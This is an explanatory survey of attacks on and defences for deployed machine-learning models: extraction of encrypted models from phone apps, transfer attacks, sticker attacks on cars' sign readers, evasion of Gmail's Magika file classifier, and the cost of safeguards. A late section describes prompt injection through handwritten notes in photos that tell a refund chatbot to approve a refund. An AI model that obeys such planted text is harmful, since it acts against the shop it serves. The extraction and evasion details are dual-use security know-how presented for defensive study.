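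Many makers encrypt the model file, which stops people who only unpack the app. But an ordinary inference engine cannot compute on encrypted parameters, so the app has to decrypt them on a phone that the attacker owns and can inspect. Downloading the model only when the app needs it has the same weakness, since a readable copy still ends up in the phone's memory.

Sun and colleagues tried to extract models from apps that encrypt them. They got the model to run in 29 cases and recovered an unencrypted copy in 18 of them, or 62% (the paper gives 66%). Most of these apps kept the unencrypted copy in memory until they had finished using it. One loan app encrypted each model separately, then bundled them and encrypted the bundle, but the researchers still recovered them.

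Encryption can still make theft take more work. In *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried the same approach on several newer apps, but it failed for nearly half of the encrypted models. Some apps used unfamiliar decryption functions, and some models were recovered without the information needed to use them. These problems hinder an automated tool more than a determined person with a single target.

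### Does quantization protect a model?

Eslami Abyane and Hemmati (2021), in *Robustness Analysis of Deep Learning Frameworks on Mobile Platforms*, concluded that quantization can be a low-overhead defence against adversarial examples, while Guyomard and colleagues write that it is no security mechanism at all. The results are compatible because they concern attackers with access to different models.

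Eslami Abyane and Hemmati started with 3,000 pictures that every model in their study classified correctly. They prepared attacks on full-precision models on a computer, then tried the altered pictures on the full-precision and quantized versions on a phone. Quantization lowered the success rate by a median of 3.55% for one gradient-based attack and 2.43% for another. The median drop was 23.77% for a third attack, which searches for a picture only just across the boundary between two labels, so even a slight shift in the boundary can undo it.

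The researchers prepared every attack on the original model, so they measured how well attacks transfer to a slightly different one. Someone who extracts the quantized model from a phone can prepare the attack on that model directly.

Quantization doesn't hide the parameters from such a person. The file stores each parameter as a whole number $q$, along with a scale $s$ and a zero point $z$, and $s(q-z)$ gives approximately the original value. With a scale of 0.02 and a zero point of 10, for example, a parameter of 0.537 becomes 37, which converts back to 0.54. Guyomard and colleagues rebuilt SafetyCore's model this way and saw no significant difference between the rebuilt and quantized versions.

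Quantization made the models in the 2021 study up to 2.87 times faster, which is a good reason to use it, but a maker can't rely on it for protection against someone who has the model file.

### How many apps are exposed?

Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 apps from one US and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that contained models. Of these, 602 did not encrypt their models, which is the source of the often-repeated figure of 41%. Encryption rates differed widely between stores. On Google Play, only 26% of the apps with models encrypted them, so about 74% left them unprotected. On 360 Mobile Assistant, a Chinese store that supplied most of the sample, 66% encrypted them.

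*All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger survey, which covered 210,000 Android apps according to a review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues. The review lists its effectiveness as 48.81% for all models and 33.83% for unique ones, apparently the shares that the researchers could extract. The review also lists DeMistify, a tool that finds models in apps and reuses them.

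| Year | Apps examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,468 Android apps with models | 602 (41%) had no encryption |
| 2024 | 210,000 Android apps | 48.81% effectiveness for all models, 33.83% for unique ones |
| 2024 | 1,511 mobile apps | DeMistify reused models from 1,250 (82.73%) |
| 2025 | 403 Google Play apps | THEMIS extracted, modified and replaced the model in 327 (81.14%) |

These figures measure different things, so they do not show a trend. An app with an encrypted model counts as protected in the first row but could count as a success for the tools in the last two. The 2025 result is the most recent and perhaps the most informative. THEMIS, a tool for marking models to prove who owns them, had to copy each model, change its parameters and put the altered model back into a working app.

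Sun and colleagues contacted 12 companies whose models they had obtained, and five replied. One did not know its model could leak, another had not realized what a leak might lead to, and two said they had no practical way to prevent leaks.

### Holding the model is different from controlling the input

In their 2026 survey, Huang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of attacker. An input-level attacker controls the model's input data. A model-level attacker can copy or alter the model file. An execution-level attacker can observe or interfere with the model while it runs, for example by reading the phone's memory.

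The second position is often the easiest to reach, because the model file comes with the app. The third is practical on the attacker's own phone but much harder on someone else's. Huang and colleagues consider control over another person's input a strong assumption, since phone users normally choose what they photograph or record. They therefore caution that access to a model does not by itself let an attacker exploit other people's copies. An attacker may know which altered picture would fool the model but have no way to get it into another person's app.

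How easily an attacker can control the input depends on who normally supplies it. In an app that checks photographs of skin for cancer, the patient takes the picture, so an outsider would have to interfere with the phone or with what the camera sees. In a messaging app that uses SafetyCore, the sender chooses the picture that the recipient's phone will check, which gives an attacker the control that Huang and colleagues describe as hard to obtain. Identity checks can give similar control, because the person trying to deceive the model is in front of the camera. Sun and colleagues found more than 100 banking and loan apps that used models on the phone, including models that compare a short video of the applicant with an identity card.

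An attacker can also alter the model. Researchers have planted hidden behaviour in models in phone apps, such as a wrong answer whenever a certain mark appears in the picture. Tsiatsikas and colleagues list a 2021 study in which this worked in 54 of 116 apps. But the change affects only the altered copy, so the attacker has to persuade other people to install it or gain access to their phones. Even a successful attack on the model may not defeat the whole product, which can have other checks.

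### One copy can help attack the others

An attacker who controls the input can use one extracted copy of the model to prepare attacks on other phones, without extracting anything from the victim's phone. All phones with the same version of an app usually have the same model, so a picture that fools one copy will fool the others if it reaches them unchanged.

The same model can also appear in many products. Sun and colleagues found one encrypted model, which checks that a live person is in front of the camera, in 81 apps. The 18 models they recovered from running apps affected 347 apps in all. Huang and colleagues describe another study that used the Android versions of apps to prepare attacks on their iPhone versions.

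*Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each customer a slightly different model. The method, VeilNN, changes both the arrangement of the layers and the parameters. In tests on standard image collections, pictures crafted to fool one copy also fooled other copies about 51% of the time, averaged over five attack methods at moderate settings. With identical copies, every successful attack would carry over. The rate rose to 80% when the attacker had the original model from which the maker derived the copies. The altered models' accuracy differed from the original's by 3.29% on average.

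Halving the attacker's success is useful, but VeilNN makes the product harder to test. Two customers with identical phones could get different answers for the same picture, so a maker could no longer test one model and assume the results apply to everyone. The experiments did not include delivering a separate model to each customer through an app store.

A copy on a phone can expose the maker's server too. Many companies run a large model on their servers and derive a smaller one from it for phones. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, measured how much the smaller model helps someone attack the larger one. They allowed up to 4,000 queries to the server model for each picture and limited the change to 8 steps out of 255 in each colour value. These are their results for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories:

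| What the attacker has besides query access | Average queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,047 | 28% |
| A model of the same design, trained separately | 864 | 82% |
| The maker's phone model, with a different design (SqueezeNet) | 1,508 | 67% |
| The maker's phone model, with a different design (MobileNetV2) | 656 | 87% |
| A pruned copy of the server model | 15 | 100% |
| A quantized copy of the server model | 14 | 100% |

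Pruning (removing a model's less important connections) and quantization are the easiest ways to make a phone model, and they helped the attacker by far the most. A quantized copy cut the average number of queries by a factor of more than 200, to around 14 per picture, so a limit designed to stop thousands of queries would be of little use. A small model with a different design, trained from scratch, helped about as much as a model the attacker could have trained alone. That comparison assumes the attacker has suitable training data, which may not be true for a specialized product.

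Hong and colleagues also tried two commercial services that produce a server model and a matching phone model. Amazon's SageMaker Edge produced phone models that were functionally identical to the server's, and attacks succeeded nearly every time with fewer than 20 queries. With Google's AutoML, the phone model gave attackers no clear advantage. The attack succeeded for 20% of pictures with it and 23% without it.

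Google's service accepted only whole-number colour values, which removed some of the smallest changes, and it returned only the predicted label. The researchers also had to approximate the phone model because its format did not support gradients. Others have since rebuilt many such models with gradients restored, so the 2022 AutoML result may understate today's risk.

A maker can train the phone model further so that it responds differently from the server model to small changes, while keeping its accuracy. Hong and colleagues report in their introduction that this reduced the transfer of attacks by 50% to 80% and that attackers needed 2 to 10 times as many queries. In their abstract, they report a reduction of up to 90% and 10 to 100 times as many queries. Either way, the phone model still helped attackers somewhat.

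An attacker who extracts a model from a customer's device can identify the public model it was built from and use that to prepare attacks. Developers often save money by starting with a public model and training it further for their own task. In *Smart App Attack*, Huang and Chen (2022) extracted the models from 53 Google Play apps built this way and identified the public model behind each one. The attacks they prepared with those public models succeeded against 38 of the apps (71.7%), including ones that recognize skin cancer and traffic signs.

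### What four kinds of protection buy

Huang and colleagues group the protections for phone models into obfuscation, authorization, trusted execution environments and watermarking. Obfuscation disguises the model's structure and parameters. Authorization makes the model work properly only inside the intended app. A trusted execution environment is a part of the phone's hardware that other software cannot read, even if an attacker controls the operating system. An owner can recognize a stolen copy by its watermark, a secret response built into the model.

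The overheads below come from their survey. Each belongs to a particular tool, so the rows are examples and not averages for each type.

| Protection | What it protects | Measured overhead | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | Secrecy of the model's structure and parameters | About 1% more time, 20% more memory and 3.2 to 59.8 MB more storage | An attacker can observe the model as it runs |
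| Authorization | Against use in another app, and against tampering | 50% to 69% longer start-up, 449 milliseconds on average | The checks run on the attacker's own phone |
| Trusted execution environment | Secrecy while the model runs | For a language model, 5.2% to 28.3% longer before the first output and 1.3% to 4.9% afterwards | Limited memory and poor access to graphics chips; faster designs can leak the model |
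| Watermarking | Evidence of ownership after a theft | Up to 12.76% lower accuracy when the model's labels are unavailable | Changes to a stolen copy can hide the secret response |

Obfuscation seems to slow a model very little, but the extra storage it needs could be larger than the model itself. ModelObfuscator, the tool in the table, resisted people who examined the file but not those who observed the model while it ran. With DynaMO, the next tool from the same developers, the share of parameters that attackers could extract fell from 98.76% to 52.52%, but memory use rose by 28.1%. An obfuscated model still has to give the same answers as the original, so the original calculation has to take place somewhere on the phone. Sun and colleagues also point out that someone who only wants to use a model doesn't need to understand how it works.

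The authorization tool in the table, MMGuard, ties the model to a key derived from the app's signature and checks that nobody has changed the file. It worked automatically on 37 of 43 apps. Huang and colleagues warn that an attacker could study or modify the code that performs these checks, but they cite no demonstrated attack on MMGuard itself. A startup delay of nearly half a second may be acceptable in a photo editor but annoying in an app people open many times a day.

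Trusted execution environments offer stronger protection because they do not rely on software that the phone's owner can change. Their main problem is speed, because they have little memory and cannot easily use the graphics chip. In Sun and colleagues' survey, 54% of the apps with models used that chip. Many designs therefore keep the secrets in the trusted environment and do most of the arithmetic on the much faster graphics chip, using disguised parameters.

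Suppose a layer multiplies its input $X$ by a table of parameters $W$. The trusted environment sends the graphics chip a disguised table $\widetilde{W}$, receives $X\widetilde{W}$ and removes the disguise to get $XW$. Adding a random number to every parameter, so that $\widetilde{W} = W + R$, would be a very secure disguise. But the trusted environment would have to calculate $XR$ to remove it, which is as much work as calculating $XW$ directly. Practical designs use disguises that are easier to remove, such as reordering the columns, multiplying each column by a number, or changing only a few entries.

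*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that these shortcuts leak the model. For example, multiplying a column containing the numbers 3 and 4 by 10 gives 30 and 40, which changes their sizes but not their proportions. When a maker starts with a public model and trains it further, the proportions also stay close to those in the public version, so an attacker can match the protected model against it. With repeated observations and a little labelled data, typically less than 1% of the original training set, the researchers built close substitutes for the protected models. They tested an image classifier and three language models.

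The attack defeated three designs published in 2025, ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO. Huang and colleagues had listed the first two among the available defences only two months earlier. Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger disguise, which reduced the substitute's accuracy to roughly what an attacker could achieve through queries alone. They tested it only against their existing attack and do not claim it is secure in general. Running the entire model inside the trusted environment avoids this leak, but the phone needs enough protected memory and the product must be able to tolerate the delay.

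Watermarking doesn't prevent theft, but it can help identify a stolen copy. *THEMIS* presents a tool for app stores, which could mark a developer's model and later test suspicious apps for the secret response. A thief might convert the model to another format or add code that changes its outputs, and either could make the watermark harder to recognize. Evidence of copying may still be worth some loss of accuracy to a company that licenses its model to others, but it would not help a nudity filter catch images it would otherwise miss.

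An attacker can query even a well-hidden model on their own phone, where no server can limit the number of queries. Tsiatsikas and colleagues list a 2023 black-box attack on phone models that succeeded 99.12% of the time with 77 queries. Of the 44 papers in their review on defences for on-device models, about half deal with theft and none with adversarial examples, although roughly a third of the attack papers do. Defences against adversarial examples exist in the wider literature, which their search did not cover. Deception is probably a bigger concern than theft for a service like SafetyCore. Hiding the model file can slow an attacker down, but the classifier also has to withstand altered pictures.

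## When does fooling the model defeat the whole product?

An altered picture that fools the classifier in Google's SafetyCore also fools the messaging app, because nothing else checks the picture before the app decides whether to blur it. Other products use more software around the model. A car can process camera images of a road sign for several seconds before it has to report the sign, and a mail service can run an attachment through several scanners. Depending on the design, an attacker has to defeat every check or only one.

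*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) draws on full access to deployed systems with millions of users. The weaknesses they found were often in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, and making each model more accurate would not have fixed them. Researchers have since measured how attacks on a model affect the whole product in two commercial settings, with opposite results.

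### Thirty attempts to hide a sign

Many new cars read road signs with a camera and show them on the dashboard. Researchers have designed stickers and posters that make a sign-reading model miss a real sign (a hiding attack) or report one that isn't there (an appearing attack), but they tested nearly all of them on research models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested three published hiding attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, on four recent cars. It lists five candidate cars, from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, but doesn't identify the four tested.

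The researchers could not inspect the cars' software, so they used transfer attacks. They prepared each attack on two public detection models, printed the results, and stuck them on a STOP sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign. One car recognized only STOP signs, two recognized only speed-limit signs, and one recognized both. This gave five pairings of car and sign, or 30 combinations across the three attacks and two public models. They drove past each altered sign three times and counted the attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

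Two combinations worked on all three drives and the other 28 never worked, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. The attacks' designers had reported an average of 51.6% when transferring them between research models. Those earlier results did not predict which attacks would work here. FTE had the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8%, and its designers had also fooled a commercial car, but it failed on all four cars in this test. RP2 had the lowest rate, 18.9%, but was used in one of the two successful combinations.

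Both successful attacks were against the same car's STOP-sign reader. That car's owners are still at risk despite the low average, because an attacker who knows the car can choose a sticker that works. Wang and colleagues told the manufacturer what they had found.

### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

The researchers noticed that the cars did not simply display what the camera saw at that moment. To investigate, they showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign and its location in memory every time until they had passed it, a design that Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization. Ordinary object tracking, which follows an object from frame to frame, typically drops it within three seconds.

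A car that stores the signs it has recognized needs to recognize each one only once. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed every time the car could recognize it, while an attack that fakes a sign needs to succeed only once.

Suppose the car gets 20 independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches. If a hiding attack succeeds 90% of the time at each chance, it hides the sign for the whole approach with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. If an appearing attack succeeds only 10% of the time at each chance, the probability that it fails on all 20 is also $0.9^{20}$, so it fakes a sign at least once in about 88% of approaches.

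A maker could require more evidence before the car stores a sign, but this makes signs easier to hide. If the car in the example had to recognize a sign at three of the 20 moments, the appearing attack's success would fall from 88% to 32%, and the hiding attack's would rise from 12% to 68%. The better setting depends on whether a missed sign or a falsely detected one does more harm.

Wang and colleagues turned the same reasoning into a measure that other researchers can calculate without buying cars. If a model can detect a sign from a distance $d$, the car travels at speed $v$, and it needs a time $t$ to memorize a sign, then it gets about $m = d/(vt)$ chances. They divide the distance into $n$ equal stretches and measure the share of video frames in which the attack succeeds in each, $f_i$. Each stretch contains $m/n$ chances, so the estimated success rates for the whole approach are

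$$\text{hiding} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,m/n} \qquad\qquad \text{appearing} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-f_i)^{\,m/n}$$

Earlier studies mostly averaged the success rate over all frames. The table compares that average with the new estimate for printed attacks on a STOP sign. "Known model" is the model the researchers used to prepare the attack, and "other models" is the average for six models they had not used.

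| Hiding attack | Known model, average frame | Known model, whole approach | Other models, average frame | Other models, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

A hiding attack fails if it is weak over any one part of the car's approach. Against the model it was prepared for, RP2 succeeded in every frame from 25 to 30 metres away but in only 10% of frames from 5 to 10 metres, where the car would probably detect the sign. The averages over six models can conceal large differences between them, which may explain why RP2 scores higher on models it was not prepared for.

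Appearing attacks, which fake a sign, benefit from the same arithmetic. Against the known model, SIB's appearing version succeeded in only about a third as many frames as its hiding version, but its estimated success over a whole approach was 87.6%, compared with 45.1% for hiding. Against the other models, the estimates were 64.2% for appearing and 12.4% for hiding. An attacker also gains little by refining an appearing attack. One published refinement raised RP2's average success per frame by 22%, but its estimated success over a whole approach rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

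### How far the car results reach

Memory cannot be the whole reason that most of the attacks failed. The one car that did not keep signs in memory was not fooled on any of its 18 drives past altered signs, and the only car that any attack fooled did keep them in memory. At least some of the attacks probably failed because attacks prepared on public models do not transfer well to the models in these cars.

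The researchers also drove at only 5 mph, the limit on the rooftop car park they used, in sunny afternoon light. A car at 5 mph takes six times as long to cover a given distance as one at 30 mph, so it gets six times as many chances to memorize a sign. By the study's formula, the same stickers should work more often at ordinary speeds than they did in the tests.

The formula needs a value for $t$, but the experiments showed only that it is at most about one second, because the cars remembered signs shown for that long. Wang and colleagues averaged their estimates over values from 0.05 to 1 second. For RP2 against its known model at 30 mph, a $t$ of one second gives about a 15% chance of hiding the sign, but half a second gives about 2%.

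The formula also assumes that an attack's chances of working in each frame are independent. Successive frames show the same sticker in almost the same light, so an attack that works in one frame is likely to work in the next. That makes hiding easier than the formula predicts, and faking harder. However, Evtimov and colleagues found that the output under physical attacks varied so much between video frames that they suggested using the inconsistency as a warning sign. Real attacks probably fall between full independence and full agreement across frames.

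With only three drives per combination, an attack that works half the time would fail every time in one case out of eight. However, the attacks failed in all 84 drives across the 28 unsuccessful combinations, so it is unlikely that many of those combinations were that effective. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023, but they counted all sales by the five candidate brands and tested only one model from each of four.

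The largest gap in the study is that it did not test fake signs on the real cars, although its analysis found that faking a sign is the easier attack. The tests also recorded only what the car displayed. A driver who is paying attention can still see a STOP sign with stickers on it, and hiding a sign from the model would matter more in a car that brakes for signs by itself.

### A sorter in front of Gmail's scanners

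In Gmail's malware check, one model's mistake could keep a malicious file from reaching the scanner most likely to catch it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied Magika, a model Google uses to identify file types. Magika is not a vision model, since it reads bytes instead of pictures, but the study is relevant here because few others follow an attack from a learned component through a large commercial service to a repair.

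Gmail receives too many attachments to run its most thorough scanners on all of them. A fast check first looks for the signatures of known malware. If it finds none, Magika and some older tools identify the file's type and send it to a specialized scanner, such as one for PDFs. Google reported that Magika improved file identification by 12% over the previous rules and allowed specialized AI scanners to examine 11% more files.

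The specialized scanners can only catch malicious files that are routed to them. Suppose the PDF scanner catches 95% of the malicious PDFs it receives, while a scanner for another file type catches 5% of those sent to it. If every PDF reaches the PDF scanner, Gmail catches 95% of malicious PDFs. If an attacker can misroute 90% of them, Gmail catches 14% (10% of 95% plus 90% of 5%). Improving the PDF scanner to 100% would then add only half a percentage point.

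A file could be misrouted by changing only a few bytes. Google had released Magika publicly, and Gmail used the same parameters, so the researchers could prepare a white-box attack. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, from the beginning, middle and end. The researchers tested seven common formats, including PDF, Word and ZIP, and made only changes that would leave a file working. By changing 13 bytes, they made Magika misidentify 90% of the files. With no limit on the number of bytes, they succeeded every time.

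These success rates are for attacks on the model alone. To test the whole product, the researchers obtained Gmail's permission and successfully delivered a malicious PDF to an account of their own. They had to do more than fool Magika. Gmail also considered file extensions and apparently sent any file ending in .pdf to the PDF scanner, regardless of Magika's classification. The researchers therefore left off the extension, which might keep some recipients from opening the file. They also had to get past the older identification tools, and they chose malware that popular antivirus programs did not recognize. They report this as a proof of concept and give no success rate for Gmail as a whole.

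Magika's developers had never presented it as resistant to attack, and in their paper they invited people to look for adversarial examples. Gmail added it alongside other tools because it was more accurate for many file types, then came to depend on it for those types. Any team that adds a better classifier to an existing security check could come to depend on it in the same way without deciding to. The car's memory gave the model many chances to correct a miss, whereas Gmail acted on one classification of each file.

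### A secret step before the model

The researchers looked for a way to keep Magika public while protecting the version in Gmail. They first retrained the private model from a different random starting point. An attacker who used one similar model to prepare 10-byte changes succeeded 35% of the time, compared with about 90% against a known model. But an attacker who trained several similar models and looked for changes that fooled all of them made up most of the difference.

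Other ways of making the private model differ from the public one failed in much the same way. The researchers tried reading bytes from secret positions in the file, but an attacker with enough substitute models still exceeded 90%. They also tried the training method that Hong, Carlini and Kurakin proposed for separating a phone model from its server model. It helped against an attacker with only the public model, but much less against one who trained more models the same way.

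The researchers' defence scrambles the bytes with a secret key before they reach the model. It uses AES, a standard encryption method that mixes each 16-byte block over repeated rounds. Full encryption would leave no pattern for a model to learn, so the researchers apply a single round and train the private model on the result. The same input always produces the same scrambled bytes, which lets the model learn to recognize file types. An attacker can build similar models with other keys, but the changes that fool those models mostly don't fool the one in Gmail.

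In the test, an attacker trained 512 substitute models, each with its own key, and looked for changes that would fool all of them. Changing 50 bytes then succeeded 20% of the time. The earlier attack succeeded 90% of the time with 13 bytes, but that attacker had the exact model. A fairer comparison is with the secret byte positions, where the attacker also had to rely on substitutes and still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

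Scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. Nasr and colleagues say that one round has little effect on accuracy, but that more rounds reduce it significantly. Google also has to train a separate private model and keep the key secret. It deployed the defence in Gmail despite these drawbacks.

The researchers acknowledge that the defence has limits. Someone who obtained the private model and its key could attack it directly, and an attacker with a large budget could still search for working changes by sending many files. Changing many bytes can cause mistakes even if the changes are random. Nobody inspects the individual bytes of an attachment, so malware authors have little reason to keep their changes small, and a rise from 13 bytes to 50 is not in itself much of an obstacle.

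It is also unclear whether the method would work for pictures. Nasr and colleagues suspect it succeeds because file types differ so much that the differences survive scrambling. A vision model relies on finer patterns among neighbouring pixels, which scrambling could destroy. A maker who ships the model to customers would also have to ship the key.

### Do real attackers do this?

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023) takes one side of a long dispute, arguing that people who attack learned systems use simpler methods than the ones researchers study. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, several of whom work in industry, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no real incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

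They also obtained data from a security company whose model detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the model was unsure about some 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers looked closely at a small subset of the rest and found tricks known for decades.

This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. A successful adversarial example can make a model misclassify a page with confidence, and that page would not have been among those the model was unsure about. An incident database can miss such attacks too, because a victim may never learn how an attacker got through. Apruzzese and colleagues concede this, adding that real attackers may compute gradients but "we cannot prove it (yet)".

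Apruzzese and colleagues make a stronger case about the effort an attack takes. Researchers often measure an attack by the number of queries it needs, but it also takes the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution. The third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker who wants to start stealing passwords this week might well prefer the third-placed team's approach. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, only three gave any cost in dollars.

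Access limits attackers too. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders had the access needed for a white-box attack on their system. Without the requirement for access to the model itself, the share rose to 34.6%. The number of queries they allowed tended toward extremes:

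| Queries an outsider can make | Share of respondents | Black-box attack papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | About 16% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| Unlimited | About 16% | – |

Most of the research thus assumed a query limit that few real systems impose, though an attack that needs 500 queries also works where queries are unlimited. The survey covered all kinds of AI systems, and respondents could report only the access they knew about, so the true share of exposed models may be higher than 4.1%.

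*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies this argument to systems that detect intruders on a computer network, noting that outsiders can neither see such a model's gradients nor query it freely. That assumption seems reasonable for a detector inside a company's own network, but not for a model in a phone app.

Nasr and colleagues, several of whom also built Magika, accept that documented gradient attacks on real products are very rare. They give the usual explanation that an attacker almost always has an easier option. To fool an image classifier, for example, an attacker can often just change the brightness or try random pictures until one works. But they argue that Gmail was an exception. Fooling the small model that sorted files was easier than disguising malware from a sophisticated scanner, so a sensible attacker would have chosen an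 adversarial example. They add that an attacker could run much the same search by trial and error without gradients, so their absence would not make the product safe.

Their attack shows that the method could have been worthwhile, but not that any criminal used it. The claim that it was easier is also open to question. Nasr and colleagues call disguising malware from scanners laborious, whereas other researchers say it is simpler to get past antivirus software with cheap, widely available "packing" tools, which conceal a program's contents. Neither group has settled the question by comparing the hours or money each method takes.

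### When the rest of the system is enough

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) recommend that a hypothetical criminal use packing, which compresses or encrypts a program to hide its code. They argue that most companies should protect the system around a model before paying for a model that resists attack, since such models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

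A robust model is worth choosing if it makes fewer errors overall than the ordinary one. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the ordinary model, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $z$ the accuracy lost by choosing the robust model. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the robust model errs equally often on attacks and ordinary inputs, and that all errors are equally harmful. The ordinary model then errs on a share $(1-p)(1-A)+p$ of inputs, and the robust one on $1-A+z$, so the robust model makes fewer errors when $z < pA$. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must lose less than 0.95 percentage points, which means it must be more than 94.05% accurate. This calculation leaves out the extra cost of training the robust model.

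The answer changes quickly when attacks do more damage than ordinary mistakes, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. If a successful attack costs $k$ times as much as an ordinary error, their equation gives

$$z = \frac{kpA}{1-p+kp}$$

With $k = 10$, the robust model can lose up to 8.7 percentage points and still be worthwhile. But if only one input in 10,000 is an attack, the limit at the same $k$ falls to about 0.1 points. A maker therefore needs at least a rough idea of how often attacks occur. Raff and colleagues suggest carefully checking a random sample of the model's answers to get an upper bound on $p$.

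They also describe cases in which a change outside the model would have helped more. In China, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass the face check in a government tax system, and obtained $77 million with fraudulent invoices. Requiring people to register in person and then sign invoices with a cryptographic key would have made the fraud much harder, even if the face model was easy to fool. In another case, researchers copied and evaded one model in a commercial spam filter, but other parts of the filter kept working.

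Facebook's spam detector deliberately uses this layered design. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, it has four layers that mix learned models with other techniques. The early layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to probe the system with many queries, and only a few messages reach the deep-learning model at the end. A spammer has to get past every layer, and the answer comes after a delay, so it is hard to tell which layer caught a message. Evtimov and colleagues similarly found in 2020 that even attackers who knew every detail of a system seldom succeeded on the first try. They recommend that products stop returning answers after several suspicious inputs.

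None of this works as well when the attacker can practise on a private copy. Raff and colleagues make an exception for products that put the model in customers' hands, and cite the antivirus program Cylance. Outsiders studied the program on their own computers, found which text it associated with trusted software, and added that text to malware so that the malware was classified as harmless. Raff and colleagues consider a robust model one of the few workable remedies in that case. By the same reasoning, the phone models described earlier are among those most worth making robust, particularly when a stranger can choose the input.

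### Instructions written in a picture

Multimodal chatbots can be attacked with words placed in a picture. The model can read the words and may follow them as if they came from the product's developer. Ordinary handwriting may be enough, so an attacker needs no gradients, copy of the model or special software.

Suppose a shop uses a chatbot to assess photos of damaged goods, and a customer's photo includes a handwritten note telling it to approve the refund. If the chatbot can issue refunds itself, following the note costs the shop money. If it only describes the damage, and ordinary code limits the refund amount and sends unusual claims to a person, the same note may have no effect. Models can differ in how often they follow such notes, and an update can change how often a model does so, so the shop would have to include these notes in its regular tests.

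## Which safeguards against attack fit a product's time and computing budget?

A safeguard that runs alongside a model has to share the time available for each frame. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured YOLO-small, a compact object detector, on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a computer board for robots and vehicles. It processed 66.9 frames per second, or one about every 15 milliseconds. If a product's camera delivers 30 frames per second, the product has 33 milliseconds to process each one. That leaves about 18 milliseconds for safeguards and any other processing, so the detector and its safeguards together can take at most 2.2 times as long as the detector alone.

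A second processor could relax this limit by checking one frame while the first starts on the next. The product would then keep up with the camera, but the check would still delay each answer and use extra energy.

### Time, accuracy and protection compared

Wu and colleagues compared AdROD, their own defence, with several others. The attacks in the table add a patch to pictures of stop signs or cars. They succeed if the detector misses the object, mislabels it or puts it in the wrong place. Accuracy is mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when the detector finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones. The times in the table assume that the detector alone takes 15 milliseconds.

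| Safeguard | Running time (detector alone = 1) | Time per frame | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Attack success, stop signs | Attack success, cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 15 ms | 0.562 | 72.8% | 91.3% |
| Adversarial training on stop signs | 1 | 15 ms | 0.539 | 19.0% | 61.4% |
| LGS (smooths sharp detail) | 1.1 | 16 ms | 0.472 | 52.1% | 64.8% |
| SAC (finds and removes patches) | 5.6 | 84 ms | 0.558 | 72.8% | 64.4% |
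| JPEG compression | 6.7 | 100 ms | 0.537 | 75.1% | 89.5% |
| AdROD, always on | 13.1 | 196 ms | 0.541 | 19.5% | 24.7% |
| ObjectSeeker (covers parts of the picture) | 96.6 | 1,440 ms | 0.557 | 65.1% | 91.3% |

Only adversarial training and LGS fit within 33 milliseconds. The multiples appear to include the detector's own running time, because Wu and colleagues divide each system's running time by that of the bare detector. SAC would then add 4.6 times the detector's time, or 69 milliseconds. If the multiples covered only the added time, LGS would still just fit, and the slower safeguards would exceed the limit by more.

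A second version of AdROD runs a simple check on every frame and switches on the full defence only when needed. The paper's figure for this check definitely covers added time alone. The check adds 0.03 times the detector's running time, or less than half a millisecond, for a total of 1.03 times.

These multiples may not carry over to other hardware. Wu and colleagues attribute the slowness of JPEG compression to encoding on the board's general-purpose processor, so a device with a dedicated JPEG circuit could compress images much faster. That speedup would hardly matter here, since compression barely hindered the attacks.

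### Paying during training

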